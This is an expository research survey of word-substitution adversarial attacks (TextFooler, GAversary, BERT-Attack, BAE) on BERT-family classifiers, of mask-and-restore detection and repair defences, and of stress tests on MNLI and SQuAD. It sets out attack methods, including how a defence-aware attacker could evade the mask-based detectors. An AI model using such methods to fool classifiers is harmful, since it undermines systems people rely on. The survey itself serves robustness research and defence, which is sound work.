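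$$PR=\frac{\text{versions in the region with the correct label}}{\text{all versions in the region}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality implies that the estimate from 5,000 draws is within 2.5 percentage points of the true value with at least 99.5% probability. For BERT on IMDB, $PR$ was above 0.9 in 90.66% of the regions.

Both results can hold because the regions are enormous. Suppose a review has 50 replaceable words, each with six options: the original and five substitutes. That gives $6^{50}$ versions, or about $8\times10^{38}$. If only one in a billion fooled BERT, there would still be about $8\times10^{29}$ adversarial versions, yet 5,000 random draws would almost certainly miss them all. An attacker can use the victim's probabilities after each query to check whether the last change helped, and so combine small changes that all move the prediction in the same direction. Random changes fall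 mostly on unimportant words or cancel out. Jin's experiment with randomly chosen words is consistent with this explanation.

Yang, Huang and colleagues take this as the reason BERT copes with ordinary variation in wording but still fails against an attacker. That seems right, but their results don't establish how rare the adversarial versions are. A $PR$ above 0.9 allows up to a tenth of the region to be adversarial, and with a margin of 2.5 points the method can't distinguish one in a hundred from one in a billion. About 9% of the regions didn't reach 0.9. Ordinary writers also don't choose synonyms at random.

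For very small edits, the team could test every possible combination of replacements and so prove robustness instead of estimating it by sampling. On IMDB, no single replacement could fool BERT in 87.3% of the regions tested, and no combination of up to three could in 61.5%. The figures for the recurrent network were 84.4% and 54.5%. On SNLI, the recurrent network did better, withstanding all single replacements in 43.1% of regions, compared with 28.6% for BERT. This undercuts the team's statement that BERT was always more robust, and it fits the TextFooler results, where BERT's advantage also disappeared on entailment.

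### Evolutionary search

TextFooler's greedy search needs relatively few queries to the victim model. According to *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), the number of queries grows with the number of words times the number of candidates per word, while for a greedy search that tries every position again at each step, it grows with the square of the number of words. However, TextFooler's search can get stuck because it never revisits a choice. A genetic algorithm avoids this by keeping a population of altered texts. In each round, it favours the texts closest to fooling the victim model, combines pairs of them, and makes some further random changes.

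*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* compared TextFooler's greedy search with a 2018 genetic search against BERT on MR, giving both the same candidates and filters. With TextFooler's loose filters, the genetic search succeeded in 95.0% of cases and the greedy search in 91.1%, but the genetic search used 3,226 queries per text and the greedy search used 77. With strict filters, the success rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The stricter filters therefore lowered the success rate by about 80 points, while the two searches differed by at most four points under the same filters.

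*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a recent descendant, GAversary. Each member of its population is a short list of replacements, such as "put 'apples' at position 2". To combine two parents, the program copies each of their replacements with a probability of one half. To mutate a list, it picks a random word that isn't a stop word, uses word vectors to find candidates that suit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that moves the victim model furthest towards a wrong answer. GAversary doesn't rank words by importance, so it can also replace words that looked unimportant at the start. It also has no part-of-speech or similarity filter.

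On MR, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. Singh and colleagues compared it with two other attacks, BAE and A2T, which reduced accuracy to 36.5% and 59.8%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words and used 133 queries, compared with 13.7% and 63 queries for BAE and 12.0% and 18 queries for A2T. It was much less effective on AG News, where it left accuracy at 73.2%. Singh and colleagues don't compare it with TextFooler, which in 2019 had reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR and 12.5% on AG News. The settings differ too much for a fair comparison, but these numbers give no reason to think that evolutionary search works better than TextFooler. GAversary's substitutions also don't always preserve meaning, a problem earlier attacks shared. In one example "describes" replaces "portray" before "themselves", and in another a "dramatic" piece of filmmaking becomes a "whopping" one.

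Some researchers have moved on to newer models. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) keeps the rank-and-replace procedure but uses large language models to help write the altered texts. *PromptRobust* (2023) applies similar edits to the instructions given to such models, and its five raters found at least 85% of the sampled edits acceptable. GAversary, however, attacks a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, the same three kinds of model that Jin and colleagues attacked seven years earlier. BERT is the only pretrained Transformer of the three, so its lead on film reviews is weak evidence about masked pretraining in particular.

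## BERT-Attack: masked models that write attacks and detect them

TextFooler takes its replacement words from a fixed table, so a word has the same candidates in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym table may list "broke", which means poor in the sense of having no money. A masked language model is more likely to predict "terrible", because it learned in pretraining to fill gaps with words that fit the text on both sides. BAE and Fudan University's BERT-Attack, both published in April 2020, get their candidates from BERT. Both are black-box attacks that keep TextFooler's method of ranking the words and then replacing them one at a time.

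### Where the candidates come from

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues at Fudan, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it replaces each word with a mask token instead of deleting it. It allows changes only to a set percentage of the most important words. It then runs the original sentence through a pretrained BERT once and takes the $K$ most probable tokens at each position.

Although BERT is a masked language model, BERT-Attack doesn't mask any words when it generates substitutes. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving "cat" in place keeps BERT's predictions closer to the original word, and a single run produces predictions for every position. BERT can probably make predictions for unmasked positions because some of the positions it had to predict in pretraining held an ordinary word instead of a mask token.

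Rare words need an extra step because BERT's tokenizer splits them into fragments and BERT predicts each fragment separately. A word of three fragments with 50 predictions each has 125,000 possible combinations. BERT-Attack uses BERT again to compute each combination's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a sequence a higher probability, and keeps the $K$ combinations with the lowest perplexity. This step strengthens the attack slightly. When Li and colleagues left split words alone, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI.

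BERT-Attack then removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, known antonyms. It searches greedily through the remaining candidates, as TextFooler does.

BAE does mask the word before BERT predicts replacements. It can also keep every original word and insert new ones by placing a mask token to the left or right of an important word for BERT to fill. One of its examples turns "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the victim model's label changes from positive to negative. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes a later attack that can also merge two neighbouring words into one.

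Inserting words makes BAE much stronger. On MR, a dataset of film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% when BAE could only replace words and to 32.1% when it could only insert them. When BAE could do both at the same position, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

### Fewer changed words and fewer queries

Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT-Base classifiers and compared the results with TextFooler's. Each cell below lists accuracy under attack, the success rate calculated from it (in brackets), the share of words changed, and the average number of queries. On the entailment tests, the attacks edited only the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow from the other one.

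| Test set | Clean accuracy | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 97.8% | 15.5% (84%); 1.1%; 1,558 | 19.3% (80%); 11.7%; 4,403 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% (95%); 4.1%; 273 | 6.6% (93%); 12.8%; 743 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% (87%); 4.4%; 454 | 13.6% (85%); 6.1%; 1,134 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% (89%); 15.4%; 213 | 12.5% (87%); 22.0%; 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 7.4% (92%); 12.4%; 16 | 4.0% (96%); 18.5%; 60 |
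| MNLI, matched | 85.1% | 7.9% (91%); 8.8%; 19 | 9.6% (89%); 15.2%; 78 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 82.1% | 7.0% (91%); 8.0%; 24 | 8.3% (90%); 14.6%; 86 |

(The TextFooler figures for Yelp differ slightly from those that Jin and colleagues published.)

BERT-Attack doesn't fool BERT much more often than TextFooler does. Most of the gaps in accuracy are one or two points, which is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 texts. But BERT-Attack changes fewer words and runs faster. In an average Yelp review of 157 words, it changed about six words, while TextFooler changed about twenty. It took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

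BERT-Attack was less effective than TextFooler only on SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words. Li and colleagues suggest that a masked model's replacements are less reasonable in very short texts. Their results for the premises, the longer sentences of each pair, fit this explanation. On premises, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 16.1% on SNLI and 11.9% on matched MNLI, while TextFooler reduced it to 20.8% and 25.3%.

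BERT sometimes misclassifies a text after a word change that barely affects its meaning. One negative IMDB review complained that a television adaptation had altered the facts of a novel "to make the story more 'horrible?'". Replacing "story" with "plot" changed BERT's classification to positive.

### "The food was good"

If "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the meaning of the review. A classifier that then changes its label to negative is correct, but an attack program without a further check would count the change as a successful attack.

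Masked models suggest antonyms because pretraining rewards them for giving high probability to words that occur in a given context, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. BAE therefore adds a sentence encoder with a similarity threshold of 0.8, a part-of-speech check for replacements and, in sentiment tasks, an antonym filter. The encoder is a weak safeguard, since Chiang and Lee found that sentence-encoder similarity scores hardly distinguish antonyms from synonyms. The antonym filter removes "bad" but not every replacement that weakens the original word. In another of BAE's examples, a "great" server becomes a "decent" one.

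Li and colleagues admit that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. They had three people label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the majority gave the correct label to 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered reviews. On MNLI, the figures were 90% and 70%, so perhaps a fifth of the altered texts counted as model errors there had a different correct label after the change. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop on MNLI to the many words that the two sentences in each pair share. Another possible cause is that they filtered out antonyms only in sentiment tasks.

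Human ratings of BAE are mixed. On one dataset, three annotators rated its replacement-only texts 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's texts and 4.26 for the originals. They also recognised the original sentiment slightly more often in BAE's texts than in TextFooler's. But the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected imply that both BERT-Attack and BAE preserve meaning even less often than TextFooler.

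### Does an attacker built from BERT hurt BERT most?

It seems plausible that BERT's own suggestions would exploit weaknesses that a fine-tuned BERT has inherited from the same weights. A high success rate against BERT isn't evidence for this, because BERT may be just as weak against other candidates, and other victims may be just as weak against BERT's. A proper test needs at least two sources of candidates and two victims, with the search and the filters held fixed. If $s(c,v)$ is the success rate with candidates from source $c$ against victim $v$, the quantity of interest is

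$$D=\big[s(\text{BERT},\text{BERT})-s(\text{table},\text{BERT})\big]-\big[s(\text{BERT},\text{other})-s(\text{table},\text{other})\big].$$

A positive $D$ would mean that switching from the word table to BERT's suggestions helps the attacker more against BERT than against the other victim.

The experiments in *BAE* come close to this design. Its replacement-only version differs from TextFooler mainly in the source of candidates, and Garg and Ramakrishnan ran both on the same three victims. On MR, switching to BERT's candidates raised the success rate against a recurrent network from 69% to 70% but lowered it against BERT from 64% to 48%, which gives a $D$ of about −17 points. $D$ is negative on all seven datasets, whether BERT is compared with the recurrent network or a convolutional one, although three of the datasets have only 100 test sentences.

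The idea fails by a wide margin in the best available comparison. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the shared weights protect BERT, because words from the masked model may not change the classifier's internal vectors enough to change its prediction.

Their appendix complicates this, because their recurrent and convolutional networks used counter-fitted word vectors, the kind from which TextFooler draws its synonyms. TextFooler chooses candidates that are close to the original word in those vectors, so they barely change the input to these two networks, which would also make $D$ negative. Both effects would suggest that an attacker does worse with candidates from a model that resembles the victim. But BERT might also just cope well with any word that suits its context, whichever model suggested it.

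BERT-Attack's own results weakly suggest the opposite. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced a recurrent network's accuracy from 89.8% to 10.2%, while TextFooler reduced it to 0.3%. Against BERT, BERT-Attack did slightly better than TextFooler. Together, these results give a $D$ of about +13. However, the two attacks differ in ranking, filters and the number of words they may change. BERT-Attack altered only 2.7% of the words in the recurrent network's reviews, about half the percentage TextFooler altered, so its limit on changes could explain the whole difference.

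Neither study attacked a pretrained model outside the BERT family. XLNet would be a good victim to test because it shares none of BERT's weights, but running BERT-Attack on it would be inconclusive without a second source of candidates. The published results therefore support no firm conclusion, though they give more reason to doubt the idea than to believe it.

### Detection by masking and restoring

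The same skill can help a defender. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, built a detector, MLMD, that leaves the classifier as it is. For a text of $n$ words, it does the following:

1. It makes $n$ copies of the text and masks a different word in each.
2. A masked model, RoBERTa by default, fills each gap with its three most probable words, which gives $3n$ restored texts.
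3. The classifier labels every restored text, and MLMD computes the share that keep the label of the incoming text.

With $z(\cdot)$ for the classifier's label, $u_i^j$ for the text with the $j$-th filling at position $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equal to 1 when the labels agree and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbb{I}\big(z(u_i^j)=z(x)\big).$$

Ordinary texts score close to 1 because changing one word rarely changes the label. Adversarial texts usually score lower, and MLMD flags any text that scores below a threshold.

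Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on three datasets, four victim models and four attacks, using 500 ordinary and 500 adversarial texts per test. Two of the attacks, TextFooler and the WordNet attack PWWS, replace words, and the other two, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, edit letters. With BERT as the victim, MLMD classified 93.8% to 98.3% of texts correctly on AG News, 93.4% to 95.5% on IMDB, and 83.0% to 90.1% on the much shorter sentences of SST-2, where guessing would give 50% on each dataset. On AG News and IMDB, MLMD was only slightly better than WDR, an earlier detector, which scored higher in three of the eight comparisons.

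Half of these test texts were adversarial, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be if attacks were rare. Suppose that 1% of incoming texts are adversarial and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both adversarial and ordinary texts. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

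In Zhang and colleagues' geometric explanation, ordinary texts lie on a surface, or manifold, that a masked model has learned, adversarial texts lie off it, and restoring a word moves them back. Much of the effect has a simpler explanation. An attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text barely on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. When Zhang and colleagues removed the masked model and left the gaps unfilled, detection on AG News with BERT as the victim dropped only from 98.3% to 96.1% for TextFooler and from 93.8% to 89.3% for DeepWordBug. The masked model's knowledge of language therefore adds a few points, and most of the detection comes from the fragility of the adversarial texts.

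The cost is high. An average AG News item of 43 words needs 43 runs of the masked model and 129 of the classifier, and an IMDB review of 215 words needs 215 and 645. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, cut this by about 70%. Their version, GradMLMD, computes how strongly the classifier's loss reacts to each word's vector $e_t$:

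$$I_t=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),z(x))\big\rVert_2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. One backward pass scores every word, and GradMLMD masks only the top 30%. The news item now needs 39 runs of the classifier and the review 195. Unlike MLMD, GradMLMD requires the defender to have access to the classifier's weights.

In most of the 48 settings, skipping words lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by at most half a point or even raised it. To check whether the gradients identify the right words to skip, Zhang and colleagues compared the skipped words with those whose restoration hardly ever changed the label. The overlap averaged 86%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at least 70% of words belong to the second group, so skipping words at random would give an average overlap of at least 70%.

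RoBERTa worked better than BERT as the restoring model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text, dynamic masking and longer training. They compared only masked models, so the experiments don't show whether a causal or permutation model could do the same job.

### Repairing the text

McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023), in *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, go further and try to undo the attack. Their method, Mask-Defense, masks each word in turn and records BERT's loss for it. A high loss means that BERT gave the word a low probability. Starting with the highest-loss word, the program replaces each word with the first of BERT's 50 best predictions that is similar enough to it. The cosine similarity of the two word vectors must be at least two standard deviations above the average over all pairs of words. This requirement prevents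 the program from replacing "good" with "bad". The program changes at most three words and does not use the classifier.

In one example, TextFooler attacked a news story about an Irish football victory over Cyprus. Among other changes, it replaced "manager" with "governance" and "3-0 win" with "3-0 getting", and BERT classified the story as world news instead of sport. Mask-Defense restored "manager" and changed "getting" to "victory". BERT then classified the story as sport again, although Mask-Defense had left several other damaged words unchanged, including the manager's misspelt name.

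For each attack and dataset, McDermott and colleagues collected 1,000 attacked texts that BERT misclassified. The repair restored the correct label in 79.0% of TextFooler's texts on AG News and 75.6% on Yelp. For PWWS, it restored 68.8% on AG News and 65.7% on Yelp. About 98% of ordinary texts that BERT had classified correctly kept their label after the repair. The method needs one BERT run per word and one final classification, so it uses the classifier far less than MLMD does.

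If the repair did no harm to texts on which the attack had failed, changing three words would raise BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.8% to about 79%. This again suggests that these adversarial texts are fragile. The repair works mainly on texts just across the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier's average loss on TextFooler's AG News texts was 1.28 when the repair succeeded and 2.24 when it failed, and the other combinations of attack and dataset show the same pattern.

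Related methods restore text more freely. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) randomly masks several copies of the text and has BERT fill the gaps, while *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) has a large language model rewrite the text.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the three main studies tested an attacker who knew about the defence. McDermott and colleagues ran the attacks on undefended BERT, then repaired the finished texts. Zhang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about the defence in both the MLMD and GradMLMD papers, but only in theory. This attacker would need a text that keeps its wrong label after masking and restoring. They argue that this is hard because the masked model represents only normal text, which conflicts with the attacker's aim.

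The argument assumes that any text that fools a classifier is abnormal, but the change from "story" to "plot" is a counterexample. An informed attacker could also keep editing after the label has changed, until restoring any single word would not change it back. The loss figures for Mask-Defense suggest that this would work against it, because its repair already tends to fail on texts further from the decision boundary.

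All three studies also left BERT-Attack and BAE out of their tests. Both choose words to which a masked model assigns high probability. Because Mask-Defense looks for improbable words, it may well miss these attacks.

Other researchers have attacked defended classifiers directly. *MaskPure* (2024), which develops another mask-and-refill defence, generates new adversarial texts for every version it tests, though its IMDB results come from only 100 reviews. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tests RanMASK, a defence that hides random words without restoring them. With 30% of the words hidden, BERT's clean accuracy on AG News was 93.5%, and TextFooler still succeeded 74% of the time. Hiding 90% of the words cut TextFooler's success rate to 39% but lowered clean accuracy by about three points. BERT-Attack did worse than TextFooler in both settings, with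 success rates of 54% and 32%, so candidates from a masked model gave the attacker no advantage there. This result may not apply to MLMD or Mask-Defense, which use a masked model to restore the words.

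## Stress tests of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on inference and question answering

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) compared the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same set of stress tests. A stress test makes the same kind of change to every text, usually without targeting the weak points of a particular model. The researchers fine-tuned each model on MNLI and on SQuAD 1.1, where a model must mark the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question.

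### Six tests of inference

The MNLI tests are older than the models. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, built them after sorting through the errors of a strong recurrent network. MNLI has three labels for a premise and a hypothesis: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Four of the tests alter existing pairs, such as the premise "Then he ran" and the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete":

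- Word overlap adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Negation adds "and false is not true" instead.
- Length mismatch adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- Spelling puts one typing error in the hypothesis, for example "athleet".

The added clauses are tautologies, so they can't change the correct label ($p\wedge\text{True}=p$). The resulting sentences read oddly, but human annotators agreed with the original label for 91% of a word-overlap sample and 85% of a length-mismatch sample.

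The other two tests use new premise-hypothesis pairs. In the antonym test, the hypothesis repeats the premise with one word replaced by its antonym, as in "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" and "The Joint Venture had justified itself by success". The intended label is always contradiction. In the numerical reasoning test, a premise might be that Adam spent 1/6 of his lifetime in adolescence, and the hypothesis that he spent less than 1/6.

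The table shows accuracy in percent on the matched part of MNLI. The relative loss is in brackets, calculated as $(c-a)/c$, where $c$ is the accuracy on the clean texts and $a$ is the accuracy on the altered texts. The last two tests have no clean counterpart.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Word overlap | 61.2 (28.8) | 64.3 (28.6) | 71.0 (20.4) |
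| Negation | 57.3 (33.4) | 59.0 (34.4) | 60.0 (32.7) |
| Length mismatch | 83.7 (2.7) | 87.5 (2.8) | 87.2 (2.2) |
| Spelling | 79.5 (7.6) | 85.3 (5.2) | 83.5 (6.4) |
| Antonyms | 64.6 | 63.9 | 74.7 |
| Numerical reasoning | 56.8 | 64.9 | 63.9 |

XLNet does best on word overlap in both accuracy and relative loss, the share of its clean score that a model loses. Under negation, RoBERTa ranks second in accuracy, ahead of BERT, but last in relative loss. Under length mismatch, it ranks first in accuracy but last in relative loss. On word overlap, RoBERTa is three points more accurate than BERT, but their relative losses are nearly equal, so its lead reflects a higher clean score. Relative loss is a net figure, unlike an attack success rate, because a fixed change can turn some wrong answers into right ones.

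Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. Aspillaga and colleagues give one score per model and test. For *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned each model on MNLI and SNLI together, ten times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of clean MNLI accuracy was only about 0.2 points. Under negation, the large models averaged 62.3% for BERT (standard deviation 1.6), 60.5% for XLNet (3.3) and 60.0% for RoBERTa (2.0). BERT came last in Aspillaga and colleagues' single runs but had the highest average here, so the negation test doesn't reliably rank the models.

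Zhou and colleagues trace the instability to items that resemble one another. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on $N$ items is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc})=\frac{1}{N^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)\Big].$$

Every hypothesis in the negation test ends in the same five words, so a slight change in how the model handles those words flips thousands of answers together, and the covariances make up most of the variance. If the answers varied independently, the second sum would be zero, and the standard deviation on 9,815 items could not exceed about half a point.

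Two results hold across the ten runs. RoBERTa leads on spelling with 85.7%, against 84.3% for XLNet and 79.3% for BERT, with standard deviations below half a point. XLNet leads on word overlap with 67.5%, against 64.5% for BERT and 63.1% for RoBERTa, a much smaller margin than in the single runs.

### Errors in opposite directions

The models' errors differ more than their scores do. Aspillaga and colleagues report that under negation, BERT and XLNet mostly labelled entailed pairs as neutral (93% and 91%), while RoBERTa mostly labelled neutral pairs as entailed (85%). In the word-overlap test, BERT and XLNet again mostly labelled entailed pairs as neutral (83% and 61%), and RoBERTa again did the reverse (89%).

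It isn't clear what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all errors, because 93% of BERT's errors would be 39.7% of the test, and the most common label covers only 35.4%. They may be shares of the pairs with the label in question, or of the errors that the added clause caused. The direction is the same under both readings.

BERT errs in the same direction as XLNet, despite their different pretraining objectives, and in the opposite direction from RoBERTa, which shares its objective. The objective therefore can't determine the direction. RoBERTa's larger training text or different tokenizer might, but no one has tested either.

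It is also odd that "not" didn't push the models towards contradiction, since the crowd workers who wrote MNLI often used negation words in contradictions. Naik and colleagues found that older networks also shifted towards neutral. They suggested that the networks treat overlap between the two sentences as a sign of entailment, and that the extra words reduce this overlap. An experiment by Aspillaga and colleagues makes this explanation doubtful for XLNet. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis once cut XLNet's accuracy by about 20%, but adding it five times brought accuracy almost back to the clean level. If lower overlap were the cause, five copies should reduce accuracy more than one.

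Aspillaga and colleagues also removed the premises from the test items. All three models' accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than always choosing the most common label, and the researchers concluded that the models don't exploit words in the hypotheses that hint at the label. That conclusion is too strong, because RoBERTa reached 62% on MNLI when Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained it on hypotheses alone in *Adversarial NLI*. RoBERTa can evidently learn from such cues, and a model that combines them with the premise might still do badly when the premise is missing.

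### Does permutation training help with antonyms?

XLNet's lead of at least ten points on antonyms is the most interesting result for comparing pretraining objectives. Aspillaga and colleagues had expected RoBERTa to do best because it was trained on additional data, while XLNet and BERT were both trained on BooksCorpus and Wikipedia. Since XLNet did best instead, they suggest that permutation training may capture antonyms better.

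The premise about data is wrong for the public XLNet-Large, which was trained on far more text than BERT. Aspillaga and colleagues almost certainly used this model. They say only that they used the large models in Hugging Face's library, but their XLNet scored 89.2% on MNLI, close to the 89.8% that XLNet's developers list for the public model and above the 88.4% for the version trained only on BERT's corpora. XLNet's lead over BERT may therefore come from the extra text.

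Extra text less easily explains XLNet's lead over RoBERTa, which had at least as much text and longer training, so this lead is the stronger evidence for permutation training. Two other studies provide a check on it. Zhou and colleagues added SNLI to the fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues added SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and their own dataset, ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses that fooled BERT or RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy on the antonym test.

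| Fine-tuning data | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | XLNet's lead over RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (Aspillaga and colleagues) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 74.7 | 10.8 |
| MNLI and SNLI (Zhou and colleagues, mean of ten runs) | 72.3 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 5.3 |
| MNLI, SNLI, FEVER and ANLI (Nie and colleagues) | 75.0 | 85.9 | 88.2 | 2.3 |

XLNet comes first each time, so its lead probably isn't due to chance in a single training run. But the lead shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, and RoBERTa gains 22 points from the first row to the last with no change to its pretraining. The studies differ in other settings too, but fine-tuning data seems to matter more here than the choice between RoBERTa and XLNet. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of only 1.9 points between the smaller versions of the models (75.7% for XLNet-Base and 73.8% for RoBERTa-Base).

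The test is also a rather crude measure of knowledge about antonyms. Every correct answer is "contradiction", so a model that favours that label scores well without recognising any antonyms. The test has no matching pairs with synonyms, which would expose this bias. Some of the intended labels are also doubtful. When three annotators checked 100 pairs, at least two agreed on contradiction for 86%. XLNet scored 88.2%, which is above that level, so the top scores are weak evidence of which model recognises antonyms best.

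Break NLI also tests this kind of knowledge. Its hypotheses are made by swapping words in the premise so that the right label depends on lexical or world knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found scores of 97.6% for XLNet-Large, 97.5% for RoBERTa-Large and 95.7% for BERT-Large. If permutation training made XLNet generally better at recognizing how words relate, one would expect some advantage over RoBERTa on this test too, although such high scores leave little room for one.

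XLNet's architecture is another possible explanation. BERT marks each token as belonging to the first or second sentence, while XLNet's attention, as Yang and colleagues describe it, encodes only whether two tokens come from the same segment. Its position encoding is also relative. In the antonym test, the hypothesis is a copy of the premise with one word changed, so nearly every word is the same distance from its counterpart. XLNet's attention might find that alignment, and therefore the changed word, more easily. This is a guess, but it fits the scores about as well as the suggestion about permutation training does.

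Aspillaga and colleagues looked inside the large models for signs of antonym matching, using one sentence pair in which "sleeping up" became "waking up". Each model has 384 attention heads in total (separate attention operations that run in parallel within each layer). Attention linked the two words in 11 of XLNet's heads (2.86%), 10 of RoBERTa's (2.60%) and 6 of BERT's (1.56%). A difference of one head on one example is no evidence that XLNet handles antonyms differently from RoBERTa.

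RoBERTa beat XLNet by one point on the numerical test, but this lead is not meaningful because RoBERTa's score varied by 5.3 points between seeds in Zhou and colleagues' runs. The two models again did well on different labels. XLNet got 90% of the entailed pairs right and RoBERTa got 89% of the neutral ones, while each stayed below 74% on its other labels.

### Noise in every word

For SQuAD, Aspillaga and colleagues either introduced spelling errors throughout the passage or added a misleading sentence to it. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a correct one, with relative losses in brackets.

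| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.5 | 85.8 | 85.2 |
| Natural misspellings | 47.7 (42.2) | 54.9 (36.0) | 57.4 (32.6) |
| Swapped letters | 33.8 (59.0) | 46.1 (46.3) | 43.0 (49.5) |
| Middle letters shuffled | 28.6 (65.3) | 32.2 (62.5) | 31.9 (62.6) |
| Keyboard typos | 23.1 (72.0) | 30.4 (64.6) | 27.2 (68.1) |
| All letters shuffled | 5.5 (93.3) | 3.3 (96.2) | 4.4 (94.8) |
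| AddOneSent | 64.6 (21.7) | 70.3 (18.1) | 67.7 (20.5) |
| AddSent | 55.9 (32.2) | 61.5 (28.3) | 61.6 (27.7) |
| AddAny | 71.4 (13.5) | 77.3 (9.9) | 78.8 (7.5) |
| AddCommon | 81.1 (1.7) | 84.3 (1.7) | 83.0 (2.6) |

The five noise tests alter each word of the passage but leave the question intact. "Expression" becomes "exrpession" when two neighbouring letters are swapped, "esroxiespn" when the middle letters are shuffled, "rsnixpoees" when all the letters are shuffled, and "exprwssion" with a keyboard typo. The fifth test uses natural misspellings, where available, that people had corrected on websites with an edit history. The models still answer roughly three in ten questions correctly when the middle letters are shuffled, as in "Maluqi, a tsuretd lteneitnau" from a passage about Genghis Khan.

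BERT and RoBERTa, the two masked models, differ more here than RoBERTa and XLNet do. With swapped letters, RoBERTa is 12.3 points ahead of BERT and 3.1 ahead of XLNet. With natural misspellings, RoBERTa is 7.2 points ahead of BERT but 2.5 behind XLNet. Since BERT and RoBERTa have the same objective, something else must account for most of BERT's weakness. RoBERTa and XLNet both learned from a great deal of web text, which contains many misspellings, and all three models have different tokenizers. The tests can't separate the effects of these differences. BERT scores highest only when all the letters are in random order, where each model answers fewer than 6% of questions correctly.

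Keyboard typos did more harm than swaps, even though a typo replaces one letter and a swap moves two. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the fragments a tokenizer makes from a swapped word may resemble the original more closely, or that swaps may be more common in the pretraining text, but they did not test either explanation. The noise in these tests was also much heavier than in ordinary typing. The same models lost only 5% to 8% of their accuracy on MNLI when each hypothesis had a single misspelling. These results do not cover attacks that search for the most damaging typos.

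### Decoy sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, devised the four tests that add text to the passage. A decoy sentence looks like an answer but differs in meaning, and the model fails if it overlooks the difference. TextFooler has almost the reverse purpose, which is to catch overreactions to changes that shouldn't matter.

AddSent makes its decoys in four steps:

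1. It changes the question's meaning. Antonyms replace nouns and adjectives, and similar names or numbers replace the originals. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two in a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
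4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that really do answer the question.

AddSent then tries each surviving version on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks one at random without querying the model. People cope well with these decoys, as their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent.

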